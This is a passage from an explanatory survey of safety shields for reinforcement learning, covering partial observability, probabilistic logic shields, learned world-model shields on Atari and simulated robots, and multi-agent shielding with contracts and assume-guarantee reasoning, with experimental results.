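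The two-step shield did far better in simulation than its guarantee required. The researchers simulated 1,000 satellites that chose their modes at random for up to ten orbits. All of them failed early without the shield, usually because they ran out of power, and all of them survived with it. The guarantee cannot explain this, since it only limits risk to 5% over two minutes and ten orbits take most of a day. The shield probably worked because a battery drains slowly, so a warning two minutes ahead leaves time to recharge. A drone near a wall may have much less time to avoid a crash.

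### Sensing, contact and delay

All the experiments in this section took place in simulation, which makes three problems of physical robots easier.

The first is sensing. The Gaussian process experiments had measurement noise with a known standard deviation of 0.001, which for the cart and pole is about a millimetre in position and 0.06 degrees in tilt. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the full state with bounded precision. A real robot often has to estimate its speed from noisy position measurements, and the error can be largest when the robot slips or hits something.

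Contact is harder to model than free motion because forces change abruptly when a foot lands or a gripper touches an object. A model that assumes smooth dynamics may be least accurate at those moments. Hopper was the only walking or hopping robot in these tests. The researchers left random disturbances out of its test because the task was already complex, but the shield still blocked the agent from moving.

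Finally, a simulator can pause while the shield calculates, but a real robot keeps moving. In the Gaussian process study's timing test, one check for the cart and pole took about 1.7 seconds with a recovery horizon of 20 steps. A real pole can fall over in that time, and the car at 20 m/s would travel 34 metres before starting its 40-metre stop. The shield can allow for a known delay by intervening earlier, but this restricts the agent more. Kim and colleagues also list real-time operation as an open problem for their shield.

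A grid shield has an advantage here because the slow calculation happens in advance and the robot only has to look up its current cell. The table can be too large for a small onboard computer, so Uppaal Coshy merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions and stores the result as a decision tree. The robot still has to know which cell it is in for the lookup to work.

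## What if the shield cannot observe the true state?

A classical shield assumes that each state's label is correct. In the first Seaquest experiment, for example, the labels came straight from the simulator. A robot has only cameras and other noisy sensors, and the software that turns their output into labels makes mistakes.

Suppose a warehouse robot uses a camera to detect boxes on the floor, and the detector misses 1% of them. The shield has a perfect model of how the robot moves and brakes. When the detector misses a box, the shield receives the label "path clear" and allows the robot to drive on. The robot hits the box even though the shield's calculation was correct for the label it received. If the robot meets 100 boxes, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

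Taking more pictures helps less than one might expect, because if the detector misses a box once, it will probably miss it again. The robot takes the pictures a fraction of a second apart, from almost the same angle and with the same glare on the floor. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss the same box in three pictures in a row only once in a million times, but here the rate is probably higher.

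### Tracking every possible state

The standard model for limited sensing is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state. Many states can produce the same observation, so the agent has to use its history to work out which states it might be in. If it knew all the model's probabilities, it could calculate how likely each state is. An absolute guarantee has to cover every possible state, however unlikely, so the shield only needs to know which states are possible.

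Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, combined shields of this kind with deep reinforcement learning. The shield starts with the set B of possible initial states. After each action a and observation z, it replaces B with

B′ = { s′ : some s in B can lead to s′ under a, and s′ can produce z }.

Suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor with a trap in cell 6. Each "forward" action moves it one or two cells, and its only sensor detects whether it has fallen into the trap. After one move, it could be in cell 2 or 3. After two moves, it could be in cell 3, 4 or 5. The shield blocks a third move because it could end in cell 6. That move would be harmless if the robot were in cell 3, but the shield can't rule out cells 4 and 5. If the robot saw a sign marking cell 3, that would be the only possible cell, and the shield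 would allow the move.

The winning region therefore consists of sets of states. An action is allowed if, whatever the robot observes next, the resulting set is also in the winning region. As with a classical shield, the computation needs the transition graph but no probabilities. The graph may contain extra transitions, but it must be exact if the shield also has to keep a goal achievable.

The model must also be right about which observations each state can produce. If it leaves out the faulty detector's misses, one false "path clear" reading removes the true state from the set, and the robot crashes as before. If it includes them, no number of clear readings can rule out a box, and the shield may never let the robot drive on. Tracking the set of possible states works well for walls that block the view, a short sensor range or an uncertain starting position, but not for a sensor that can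 occasionally be wrong about anything it reports.

### What it costs, and what it does for learning

A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states. For 37 states, that is already 137 billion. Carr and colleagues used a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for solutions to large logical formulas, to avoid listing all these sets. They computed shields for six grid environments:

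| Environment | What the agent cannot fully observe | States | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | its own position among traps | 37 | 2 seconds |
| Refuel | its position and battery level | 270 | 6 seconds |
| Rocks | which rocks are dangerous | 331 | 19 seconds |
| Evade | a faster pursuer more than 2 cells away | 4,232 | 142 seconds |
| Intercept | a fleeing robot outside its view | 4,705 | 116 seconds |
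| Avoid | the position and speed of patrols | 5,976 | 167 seconds |

The researchers also tested whether the agent needs the shield itself or only the information it uses. They gave some agents the set of possible states as an extra input and let them choose any action. They call the component that supplies this set a state estimator.

The estimator helped agents learn, but the shield helped more. In the Obstacle maze, a shielded agent with only the raw observations did far better than an unshielded agent that received the observations, the set of possible states and the list of actions the shield would have allowed. The unshielded agent still had to learn how to use this information, mostly by crashing. An agent that acts at random crashes after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it can't crash and reaches the exit after about 47 steps, so it soon finds out where the reward is.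 A shielded agent learned the maze quickly with the estimator but needed about 2,000 episodes without it.

The shield was less useful in Evade, where it rarely restricted the agent. Most of the collisions it prevented were very unlikely, and the agent could usually find another action that was just as good. The agent could also scan the whole grid instead of moving. In one recorded episode, it did this to check for the pursuer when the shield blocked two directions where the pursuer might have been. An agent acting at random reached the exit in only 8% of episodes with the shield and 1% without it.

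In Refuel, the shield could reduce the reward. It sent the rover back to a charging station whenever the battery might not last, so the rover sometimes needed several attempts to reach its goal. When episodes were very short, an unshielded agent that risked running out of battery did better.

Carr and colleagues also removed the shield after 1,000 training episodes, either suddenly or by applying it less and less often. They counted the episodes with a violation, out of 5,000, and averaged the results over the six environments:

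| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

In the Snake experiments, gradual removal worked much better than the penalties. But five violations in 5,000 episodes is a rate of 0.1%, which would be too high if each violation were a serious accident.

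### Splitting a partially observable model

The number of possible sets soon becomes unmanageable. On a 16-by-16 version of Obstacle with 257 states, computing the shield took almost two hours. On a 20-by-20 version with 401 states, the computation had not finished after 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a map, and computes a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so its shield can check moves that leave the part. If the robot could be in either of two quarters, each shield checks the possible positions in its own quarter, and the robot may take only actions that both shields allow.

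For the 401-state maze, this took 27 minutes using parts of 145 states. A part of that size has about 10⁴⁴ possible sets of states, compared with 10¹²¹ for the whole maze. The largest model with a listed size, a version of Intercept with 49,235 states, took 77 minutes.

The state counts that Carr and colleagues listed in 2025 support a smaller improvement than their claim that the method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could. The largest version of Intercept that a single shield could cover had 9,690 states, and the new method handles a version about five times larger. The gain is smaller for Obstacle and Refuel.

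Agents with the combined shields had no violations, but during training they reached their goal in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After training, both succeeded in 95%. The researchers divided each map by hand, and the method works best if few routes connect the parts. There may also be no action that all the shields allow, as with the separate pedestrian shields in the parking lot.

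### Treating sensor readings as probabilities

Many detectors give a probability that a box is present, such as 80%, which the software rounds to "box" or "no box" before it reaches the shield. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses the unrounded probability. It is a short logic program that combines the sensor readings, the agent's policy and a few safety rules.

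In their example, a car's sensor reports an obstacle ahead with a probability of 80%. One rule states that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. The shield then changes the probability of every action a in state s according to

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s),

where π is the agent's original policy, and P(safe | s) is the average safety of its actions. Actions that are safer than average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

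Suppose the agent accelerates half the time and its other actions are safe. The average safety is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 64%. Under the shield, the agent accelerates with probability 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.64, or about 22%, and the risk of a crash falls from 36% to 16%. A classical shield that rounded the 80% up to "obstacle" would have forbidden accelerating. If the sensor had reported 40%, the classical shield would have rounded it down to "no obstacle" and allowed the agent to accelerate with a 36% risk of a crash.

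#### What the shield guarantees

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original one in every state. If X is the safety of an action drawn from the original policy, shielding changes the average safety from E[X] to E[X²]/E[X], which is at least as large because E[X²] is never smaller than E[X]². The proof only compares the two policies and doesn't limit the remaining risk, so the shielded policy is still dangerous if every available action is dangerous.

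The comparison also relies on the shield's own probabilities. The detector that misses 1% of boxes does little harm if it reports a 50% chance of a box in uncertain cases. But if it reports 0.1% for a box right in front of the car, the shield will not discourage accelerating. A second theorem shows that learning converges to an optimal policy, but it assumes the shield has perfect safety information in every state, so it does not cover noisy sensors.

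The formula for π⁺ is differentiable, so a training algorithm can calculate how a small change to the policy affects the shielded policy. The agent can therefore learn about the safety of all available actions at once, without trying them. Yang and colleagues also add a penalty for states in which the shielded policy is still unsafe.

#### How much the probabilities help

The researchers compared their agent with an unshielded one and with an agent whose shield rounded the sensor readings. They tested the agents on two variants each of a star-collecting game with fires, a Pac-Man game and a car-racing simulation, with five training runs per setting. The sensors were neural networks with more than 99% accuracy.

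With these sensors, the new method caused 51% fewer violations than no shield and 25% fewer than the rounding shield, and it earned slightly more reward than either. Its advantage over the rounding shield was about the same, 26%, when Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with perfect sensors, which leave nothing to round. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the way the agent learns, although Yang and colleagues conclude that rounding is harmful even with accurate sensors.

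In car racing, the problem was missing information about speed. The sensors showed where the grass was but not how fast the car was moving, and a car that can't stop at once needs both to stay off the grass. Even with perfect sensors, the rounding shield caused 18% more violations than using no shield.

The basic version of the shield considers only the next step, so it has the problem of the car that speeds towards a cliff. Yang and colleagues extended it to look further ahead in Pac-Man. This requires sensors that cover more of the maze, and the compiled logic program grows quickly:

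| Steps considered | Sensors | Size of the compiled program | Time per evaluation | Violations (normalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 seconds | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 seconds | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 seconds | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 seconds | not measured |

### Learning a simulator from images

Someone still has to write the rules for a probabilistic logic shield or the transition graph for a shield that tracks sets of states. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) argue that the "quite restrictive assumptions" of classical shielding make it difficult to use in complex environments, especially those with continuous states or actions. They object mainly to the assumption that the safety-relevant dynamics are known in advance.

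The alternative is to learn the dynamics from the agent's own observations. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, which uses a world model. This is a neural network that compresses images into a short list of numbers, the "latent state", and learns to predict how these numbers change after each action. The shield can then simulate possible futures without generating images, and check whether the agent would stay safe for a fixed number of steps in the learned model. As the paper acknowledges, the agent's safety in reality depends on how accurately the model captures the true dynamics.

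Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a more general method. It trains these components together:

- a world model, which also predicts a cost whenever a state breaks the safety rule
- a task policy, which tries to earn as much reward as possible
- a backup controller, which ignores reward and tries only to keep the cost low
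- two safety critics, networks that estimate the future cost if the task policy stays in control.

While the agent acts, the shield works as follows:

1. It compresses the latest image, together with a memory of earlier ones, into a latent state.
2. From there, it simulates 512 possible futures. Each begins with the proposed action and then follows the task policy for the rest of 15 steps.
3. It adds up the predicted costs in each future, plus the safety critics' estimate of what comes later. This extends the view to 30 steps without a longer simulation, in which the model's errors would build up.
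4. It counts a future as safe if the total stays below the cost of one violation at the thirtieth step.
5. If at least 99% of the futures are safe, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller chooses the action.

This method simulates the agent's own policy, whereas model predictive shielding simulates the backup controller. If the test fails, the backup controller takes over without any check that it can still prevent the accident.

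#### How many simulated futures are enough?

Suppose the estimated share of safe futures should be within ε of the truth with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If the shield could simulate the real environment exactly, the number of futures it needs would follow from Hoeffding's inequality, which Galesloot and colleagues also used:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε².

With a learned model, half of the permitted error has to cover the model's mistakes, which leaves ε/2 for the sampling. The requirement becomes four times as large:

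m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε².

In the experiments, ε was 0.09, and the 2024 paper lists a δ of 0.01. With these values, an exact simulator would need 328 futures and a learned one would need 1,309. The researchers used 512, which is enough only for the exact simulator. With a learned model, the formula gives a confidence of about 75% instead of 99%.

This confidence also applies to each check separately. An agent that takes ten million steps needs ten million checks, and even at 99% confidence, the theorem would allow about 100,000 of them to be wrong.

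The condition on the model is much harder to meet than the number of samples. In the 2024 version of the theorem, the learned prediction may differ from the true one by a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, of at most

ε² / 2n²

in every state, where n is the number of steps considered. For ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the limit is 0.0000045. This ensures that the model's probability for any set of next states is off by no more than 0.15 percentage points. Over 30 steps, such errors can add up to 4.5 points, which is half of ε.

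The 2023 paper also calculates how much data would guarantee sufficient accuracy for a model built by counting transitions. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next cells, its formula requires about 14 million tries of each action in a cell to keep the error within 0.3 percentage points with 99% confidence. This is probably far more than necessary, but the agents in the Atari experiments took only ten million steps in total.

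Goodall and Belardinelli call the condition "quite strong" and suggest that the model may need to be accurate only in states that matter for safety. Earlier work shows how much data is sufficient for some simple continuous dynamics, such as linear systems, but no such result covers a neural network that learns from images.

The extension to images also assumes that the latent state retains everything in the agent's history that helps determine the true state. Training pushes the world model towards this by reducing the gap between its predictions and what it infers from the next image. But a small average gap on past images does not guarantee a small gap everywhere. If the network has learned to ignore a faint object, such as a grey box on a grey floor, the box is missing from all 512 futures, and the robot from the first example crashes just as it would have with the faulty detector.

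### The results on Atari games

The 2023 experiments used five Atari games and safety rules that Giacobbe and colleagues had written for their emulator-based shield. The agents saw only the screen. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the shielded agent with two others that used the same world model, DreamerV3. One had no safeguard, and the other received a penalty for violations that adjusted itself during training. These are the total violations over ten million steps and the best scores:

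| Game | Violations: no safeguard | Violations: penalty | Violations: shield | Best score: no safeguard | Best score: shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

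The shield reduced violations in every game, by 21% in Enduro and 97% in Kung-Fu Master, and was the only safeguard to do so consistently. In Enduro, however, an older algorithm with no world model or shield had only 108,000 violations, so the choice of learning algorithm mattered more there than the shield.

The researchers trained each agent only once, which makes the scores hard to interpret. In Seaquest, the shielded agent's best score was 30 times the unshielded agent's. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* tested an earlier version of the method with an older world model and slightly different rules. In that study, the shield reduced the best Seaquest score from 11,400 to 7,040. The reduction in violations is more credible, because it appeared in all five games and in both games of the earlier study.

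A classical shield would have allowed no violations, but the researchers considered it too unwieldy for these games and did not test one. Their method needs neither a model nor an emulator that it can rewind, but someone must still label every state the agent visits during training as safe or unsafe. The world model learns to predict violations from these labels, so it needs examples of violations. These are harmless in a game, but a robot would have to collide with things, or someone would have to supply recordings of collisions.

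### The results on simulated robots

The 2024 study used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots with continuous movements. The robot has to drive to one goal after another while avoiding marked hazards. In these tests, its only view of the scene was a 64-by-64-pixel camera image.

The original method worked poorly here because the shortest route to a goal often crosses a hazard. The task policy kept steering towards the hazard while the backup controller kept braking, and the robot could get stuck. This conflict rarely arose in the Atari games because the agent could usually earn more by staying safe.

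Goodall and Belardinelli solved the problem by also training the task policy to avoid costs. They tried three ways of doing this. One subtracts the expected cost from the expected reward, another adapts the formula for probabilistic logic shields, and the last also gives less weight to the rewards from simulated futures that end in a violation. The table compares the simplest version with an unshielded agent that received a self-adjusting penalty, averaged over five runs:

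| Task | Training steps | Return: shield | Return: penalty | Violations: shield | Violations: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, hazards only | 1 million | 17.3 | 19.2 | 9,354 | 24,996 |
| Simple robot, hazards and vases | 1.5 million | 10.6 | 15.8 | 29,720 | 52,157 |
| Two-wheeled car, hazards only | 1 million | 8.9 | 11.2 | 11,423 | 28,639 |

The shield prevented between 43% and 63% of the violations, but the agents learned more slowly. When the researchers extended training on the first task to ten million steps, the simplest version became unstable. The other two remained stable and almost matched the unshielded agent's return, with fewer than half as many violations.

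The version based on probabilistic logic shields had about four fifths of its violations in the first tenth of training. It had 17,049 in these longer runs of ten million steps, compared with 13,937 in the runs that ended after one million. Early violations are to be expected, since the world model, the safety critics and the backup controller all start out untrained. Goodall and Belardinelli concede that there are few guarantees at this stage.

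Because the learned shield drops the classical shield's assumptions, it can work from images in environments that nobody has modelled. But its guarantee then depends on the accuracy of its world model, which is least accurate when the agent explores most.

Goodall and Belardinelli suggest starting the learning process with existing recordings or expert demonstrations. The Gaussian process shield from the previous section reduces the problem by being more cautious where it has little data, but its experiments used almost exact measurements of the robot's state instead of camera images.

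## Why do several agents make shielding harder?

Even with perfect sensors, a shield cannot observe what another robot is about to do. If someone else controls that robot, the shield has to treat it as part of the environment, like the ghosts in Pac-Man. If the same designers control all the robots, they can coordinate them, but the shield then has to account for every combination of the robots' actions.

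### Treating other agents as adversaries

The safety game already has an opponent, so the simplest way to include another vehicle is to let the opponent steer it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with two delivery drones on a grid with buildings. The learning agent controls the first drone, and the second is assumed to be trying to hit it. The agent earns a reward for delivering its package and loses points for every collision and step.

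In results averaged over five runs, an agent without a shield eventually learned to avoid the second drone and earned about as much reward as the shielded agent. The shielded agent never collided with anything and learned the task much faster, because the shield handled the hard part, which was avoiding the second drone.

This guarantee holds for anything the second drone can do in the model, but it is harder to provide with more vehicles. Suppose a robot and its neighbours can each stay put or move one cell in any of four directions at each step. Away from walls, the robot has five cells to choose from. One neighbour can reach at most two of them in the same step. Two neighbours therefore always leave the robot a safe cell for that step, but three can cover all five.

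The problem gets worse over many steps. On an open rectangular grid, two pursuers as fast as the robot can always trap it eventually, a known result from the mathematical game "cops and robbers". The winning region is then empty, so no classical shield exists, even if the other two agents are delivery robots that aren't trying to catch it. In dense traffic, a shield that assumes worst-case behavior from every other agent may have no action it can allow.

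Designers can restrict the opponent, for example by assuming that other vehicles stay in their lanes, but the guarantee then depends on the other drivers doing so. Designers can also accept some risk and use a probabilistic shield, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests for airspace where other aircraft may behave very irregularly.

### Controlling every agent

If the designers control all the agents, a single shield can check the joint action, the list of what every agent is about to do. The safety game works as before, with all the agents treated as one player. But if each of ten agents has five actions, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint actions in every state. The number of joint states also grows exponentially with the number of agents, as it did with the moving obstacles in the grid world.

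The proof that learning converges under a fixed shield also does not carry over to several agents, because it assumes an environment that stays the same. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that each agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too.

A single shield must also receive every agent's proposed action before any of them acts. If the agents have no fast and reliable connection, each one needs its own shield that works without communicating with the others.

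### Why a joint shield does not split into private ones

Suppose robots A and B arrive at opposite ends of a corridor that is one cell long. Each can go or wait:

| Robot A | Robot B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| go | wait | safe |
| wait | go | safe |
| wait | wait | safe |
| go | go | collision |

A joint shield blocks only the combination in which both robots go. A private shield has to give its robot a list of allowed actions without knowing what the other robot will choose. If both lists contain "go", both robots may go at the same time. One of the lists must therefore leave out "go", even though going is safe whenever the other robot waits.

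The best possible split allows two of the three safe combinations. If each shield instead allows only actions that are safe whatever the other robot does, neither robot may ever enter the corridor. The loss grows with the number of robots. With ten robots at a junction that has room for one, a joint shield allows 11 combinations (either nobody goes or exactly one robot does), while the best split still allows only two.

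The coin example in the section on probabilistic shields has the same structure, because either fatal action was acceptable alone but the two together were not. The shield in that example had no information about the other branch, just as a robot's private shield has no information about what the other robot is choosing at the same moment.

The designers can still decide in advance which robot goes when. With synchronised clocks, robot A could have the right of way in even seconds and robot B in odd ones. Both would get through, but each would sometimes wait when the other did not need to go through.

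### Shields that communicate

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues built a central shield and a set of regional ones. The central shield checks all the agents' proposed actions together. If the combination is unsafe, it changes as few agents' actions as possible and penalises only those agents. In the corridor, it would let one robot go and make the other wait.

The researchers tested it on four small maps where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. The shield prevented every collision, but they could not compute central shields for more than two agents on these maps.

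The alternative, factored shielding, divides the map into blocks and gives each block its own shield, which monitors the agents in that block up to a fixed maximum. To cross a border, an agent must request to leave one shield and join the next, and it stays where it is unless both approve. Each shield therefore has to allow for the possibility that an agent that requested to leave will remain in its block.

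The detour through border requests costs some time. These are the average numbers of steps the agents needed after training, over ten runs:

| Map | Shortest route | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

Agents took 4% to 17% more steps with factored shields than with the central one. Agents without a shield still collided occasionally on every map. Raising the penalty for collisions was a poor substitute for a shield. When agents learned independently under a high penalty, they stopped trying to reach their targets on two maps.

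Factored shields also worked with four agents in a task set in open space. In the harder of two layouts, agents without shields caused 14,419 collisions over 20,000 training episodes, while shielded agents caused none. However, the unshielded agents earned more reward.

The saving depends on agents rarely sharing a block, because each block's shield must still handle every combination of the agents inside it. Someone also has to choose the blocks, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did by hand.

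#### Merging and splitting

Borders between blocks can leave agents stuck even when their plans are compatible. Suppose one agent wants to move into a cell that a second agent is about to leave for the next block. The first agent's shield has no information about whether the second agent will be allowed into the next block, so it has to reject the move.

*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) removes the fixed borders. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent could reach in the next k steps. When agents come close to each other, their shields merge into one that uses all their positions and intended actions. When they move apart, the shield splits again. On grid maps with four agents, this method prevented all collisions, and the agents took fewer steps than with factored shields.

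They then tested 4, 8 and 12 agents in a continuous environment where the agents have momentum and can brake. The agents never collided in the tests with dynamic shields. With 12 agents and only a penalty for collisions, one of the learning algorithms averaged 38 collisions in the first task and 44 in the second. A method based on control barrier functions also prevented every collision, but with 12 agents it earned slightly less reward.

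If all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single central shield, and the computation is as large as before. The method is therefore slowest when the agents are crowded together, which is also when they need it most. Xiao and colleagues did not analyse how the computing time grows.

The short lookahead also weakens the guarantee. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling note in a later paper on multi-agent shields that checking only k steps ahead does not ensure safety at all times. As with other short-horizon shields, a crash may already be unavoidable by the time the shield detects it.

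In a final experiment, Xiao and colleagues removed the brake and let the agents learn the dynamics from 300,000 simulated runs. The safety rate fell below 100% but stayed above 90% with up to eight agents. The researchers acknowledge that errors in the learned model could undermine the guarantee.

### Deciding without communication

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis identify two properties that private shields need to work without exchanging messages.

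First, every combination of the actions that each agent is separately allowed to take must be safe. They call this property "Cartesian", after the Cartesian product, which is the set of all combinations. The corridor's joint shield lacks this property.

Second, every shield must track its internal state without information about the other agents' actions. Suppose the water tank had a second valve with its own agent, and an open valve sometimes delivered no water by chance. If the first agent could observe only the flow, it could not distinguish a closed second valve from an open one that delivered no water. But the joint shield needs this information to enforce the wear rule. Melcer and colleagues call a shield "unambiguous" if this problem never arises.

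Their algorithm takes a finished joint shield and splits it. For each state of the shield and each label, it works as follows:

1. Pick one safe joint action. Each agent's list starts with its part of that action.
2. Take an action that is not yet on some agent's list, and work out all the new combinations that adding it would allow.
3. Add the action if all these combinations are safe and leave no ambiguity about the shield's next state. Otherwise, reject it.
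4. Repeat until every action of every agent has had its turn.

In the corridor, the algorithm might start by allowing both robots only to wait. It can add "go" to robot A's list, because B can only wait. It then has to reject "go" for robot B, because otherwise both robots could go at once. Robot A therefore has the right of way. If the algorithm had considered B first, B would have it instead.

Step 1 alone would give a safe result, but every agent would have exactly one allowed action and nothing left to learn. The later steps restore as much freedom as possible. If the joint shield was already Cartesian and unambiguous, the private shields lose nothing. According to Melcer and colleagues, this is usually true in states where the agents don't compete for the same space.

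In grid-world experiments, one of which included momentum, the shielded agents had no collisions during training or evaluation. Without a shield, there were thousands of collisions during training (Melcer, 2024). Agents with private shields performed about as well as agents with a central one.

The algorithm removes the need to communicate but not the exponential computation, because someone has to compute the joint shield first. All agents must also work out the same label, so they need the same safety-relevant information, and every robot has to follow the scheme. If even one vehicle had a human driver, at least the robots near it would again have to plan for an adversary.

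The joint shield also needs a model and a specification. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) later presented a way to learn a shield without either, for cooperative agents that can observe everything.

### Relying on each other's promises

Designers can avoid computing a joint shield by computing a small shield for each agent from only the variables that agent observes. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) shows why this usually fails at first and how to fix it.

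Their main example is a line of ten cars. The environment drives the front car, and nine agents drive the others. Once per second, each agent chooses to brake, coast or accelerate. It observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which must stay between 0 and 200 metres. If two cars touch, both stop permanently.

If each agent is a car responsible for the gap in front of it, no shield exists for any car that has another behind it. The car behind might run into it and leave it immobile, unable to control the gap ahead. Letting the driver watch the car behind would not help, because nothing the driver does can rule out that crash.

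The solution is to let each agent assume that the car behind will never hit it, and to make the shield of the car behind guarantee this. The last car's shield needs no assumption because no car is behind it. Its guarantee justifies the assumption made for the car ahead, and so on up the line. Computer scientists call this "assume-guarantee reasoning", and human drivers reason in much the same way.

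The order of the cars is essential. Suppose each corridor robot's shield similarly assumed that the other robot would never cause a collision. Robot A's shield could then let it go, on the assumption that B will keep out of the way. B's shield could do the same, and the robots would collide. Each shield would be correct under its assumption, but each assumption would rest only on the other. Brorholt and colleagues therefore put the agents in a fixed order and let each one rely only on earlier agents.

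Separate shields are much faster to compute than a joint shield. The researchers stopped computing a joint shield for just two agents after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. They then lowered the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres. For this easier rule, the joint shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the original rule, one separate shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use a copy of it.

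A second test used a chemical plant with ten connected production units. Each unit has a storage tank that must not overflow, and the last two units must never run dry because they supply the customers. One of these two cannot keep its tank filled if the units that feed it run out, so the researchers added the rule that no unit may run dry. With this rule, computing the shields took less than a second. Computing a joint shield was infeasible because the plant has more than a billion joint actions.

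It is hard to say how much freedom the agents lost, because the researchers had no joint shield to compare with at full size. In the line of cars, where the aim was to keep the gaps small, the shielded agents reached a total cost of 26,435, or an average gap of about 29 metres. The best agents trained without a shield got the average below 19 metres by risking a crash. In the chemical plant, the shielded agents did best, with a cost of 172 compared with 291 for the best unshielded ones.

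The results also depend on how the agents learned. Brorholt and colleagues trained them one at a time, ordered so that no agent depended on those still to be trained. A single shielded policy trained to control all nine cars did little better than choosing actions at random.

The shields don't need to communicate while in use. Someone coordinates them beforehand by writing the promises and putting the agents in order. Brorholt and colleagues call finding the promises "an art" and leave automating it to future work.

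#### Promises that depend on each other

Some tasks have no natural order. In June 2026, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented a method that allows agents to rely on each other in a circle. A contract in their sense is a list of promises, one for each agent, that together imply the shared safety rule. A program checks the whole list at once:

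1. It combines the model of the environment with an automaton for each promise, and starts with all positions in which nobody has broken a promise.
2. It looks for positions where the agents have no private lists of actions whose combinations all lead to remaining positions, and removes them.
3. It repeats the second step until nothing changes. If the starting position is still there, the contract is certified.

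This avoids the circular mistake in the corridor. If both robots' lists contained "go", one combination of actions would cause a collision, so the check would reject them. A contract that requires one robot, either A or B, to wait would pass.

Within a training episode, the agents still have private lists, so they lose some safe combinations, as with any other split. But they can compare several contracts. A program certifies a library of contracts before training, then tries them out and increasingly favours those under which the agents earn the most reward. The agents have to agree on the current contract and may need to share their scores, but they communicate only between episodes.

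In Pressure Plate, one of the test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through both doors to reach a goal. The rule is that the runner must never be cut off from the way back before reaching the goal. An ordinary private shield has to allow for the others stepping off their plates at any moment, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. If the other two promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the runner may go through.

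Adalat and colleagues ran tests in six environments, with two or three agents and three training runs each. In three of the environments, including Pressure Plate, ordinary private shields could not enforce the chosen rule. In the others, agents using the contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary private shields, and nearly as much as a central controller with a joint shield.

The search for contracts is only partly automatic, because someone has to supply the vocabulary for the promises, such as "this agent has not abandoned its plate". For the line of cars, the program examined 12,001 candidates and certified 22. For Pressure Plate, it examined two and certified one. The agents can recover the best safe behaviour only if some contract in the library allows it, and even then there is no proof that they will settle on that contract.

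The check also runs on a model of all the agents together, which may limit how many agents it can handle. The experiments used at most three. The method of Brorholt and colleagues avoids such a joint model, and their 2024 study tested it with nine cars and ten production units.

### When agents see different things

The shields for the line of cars work even though each driver sees only part of the road, because the order of the cars determines who is responsible for what. Without such a structure, when agents see different parts of the environment, whether suitable private shields exist is undecidable in general. This means that no algorithm can answer the question in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

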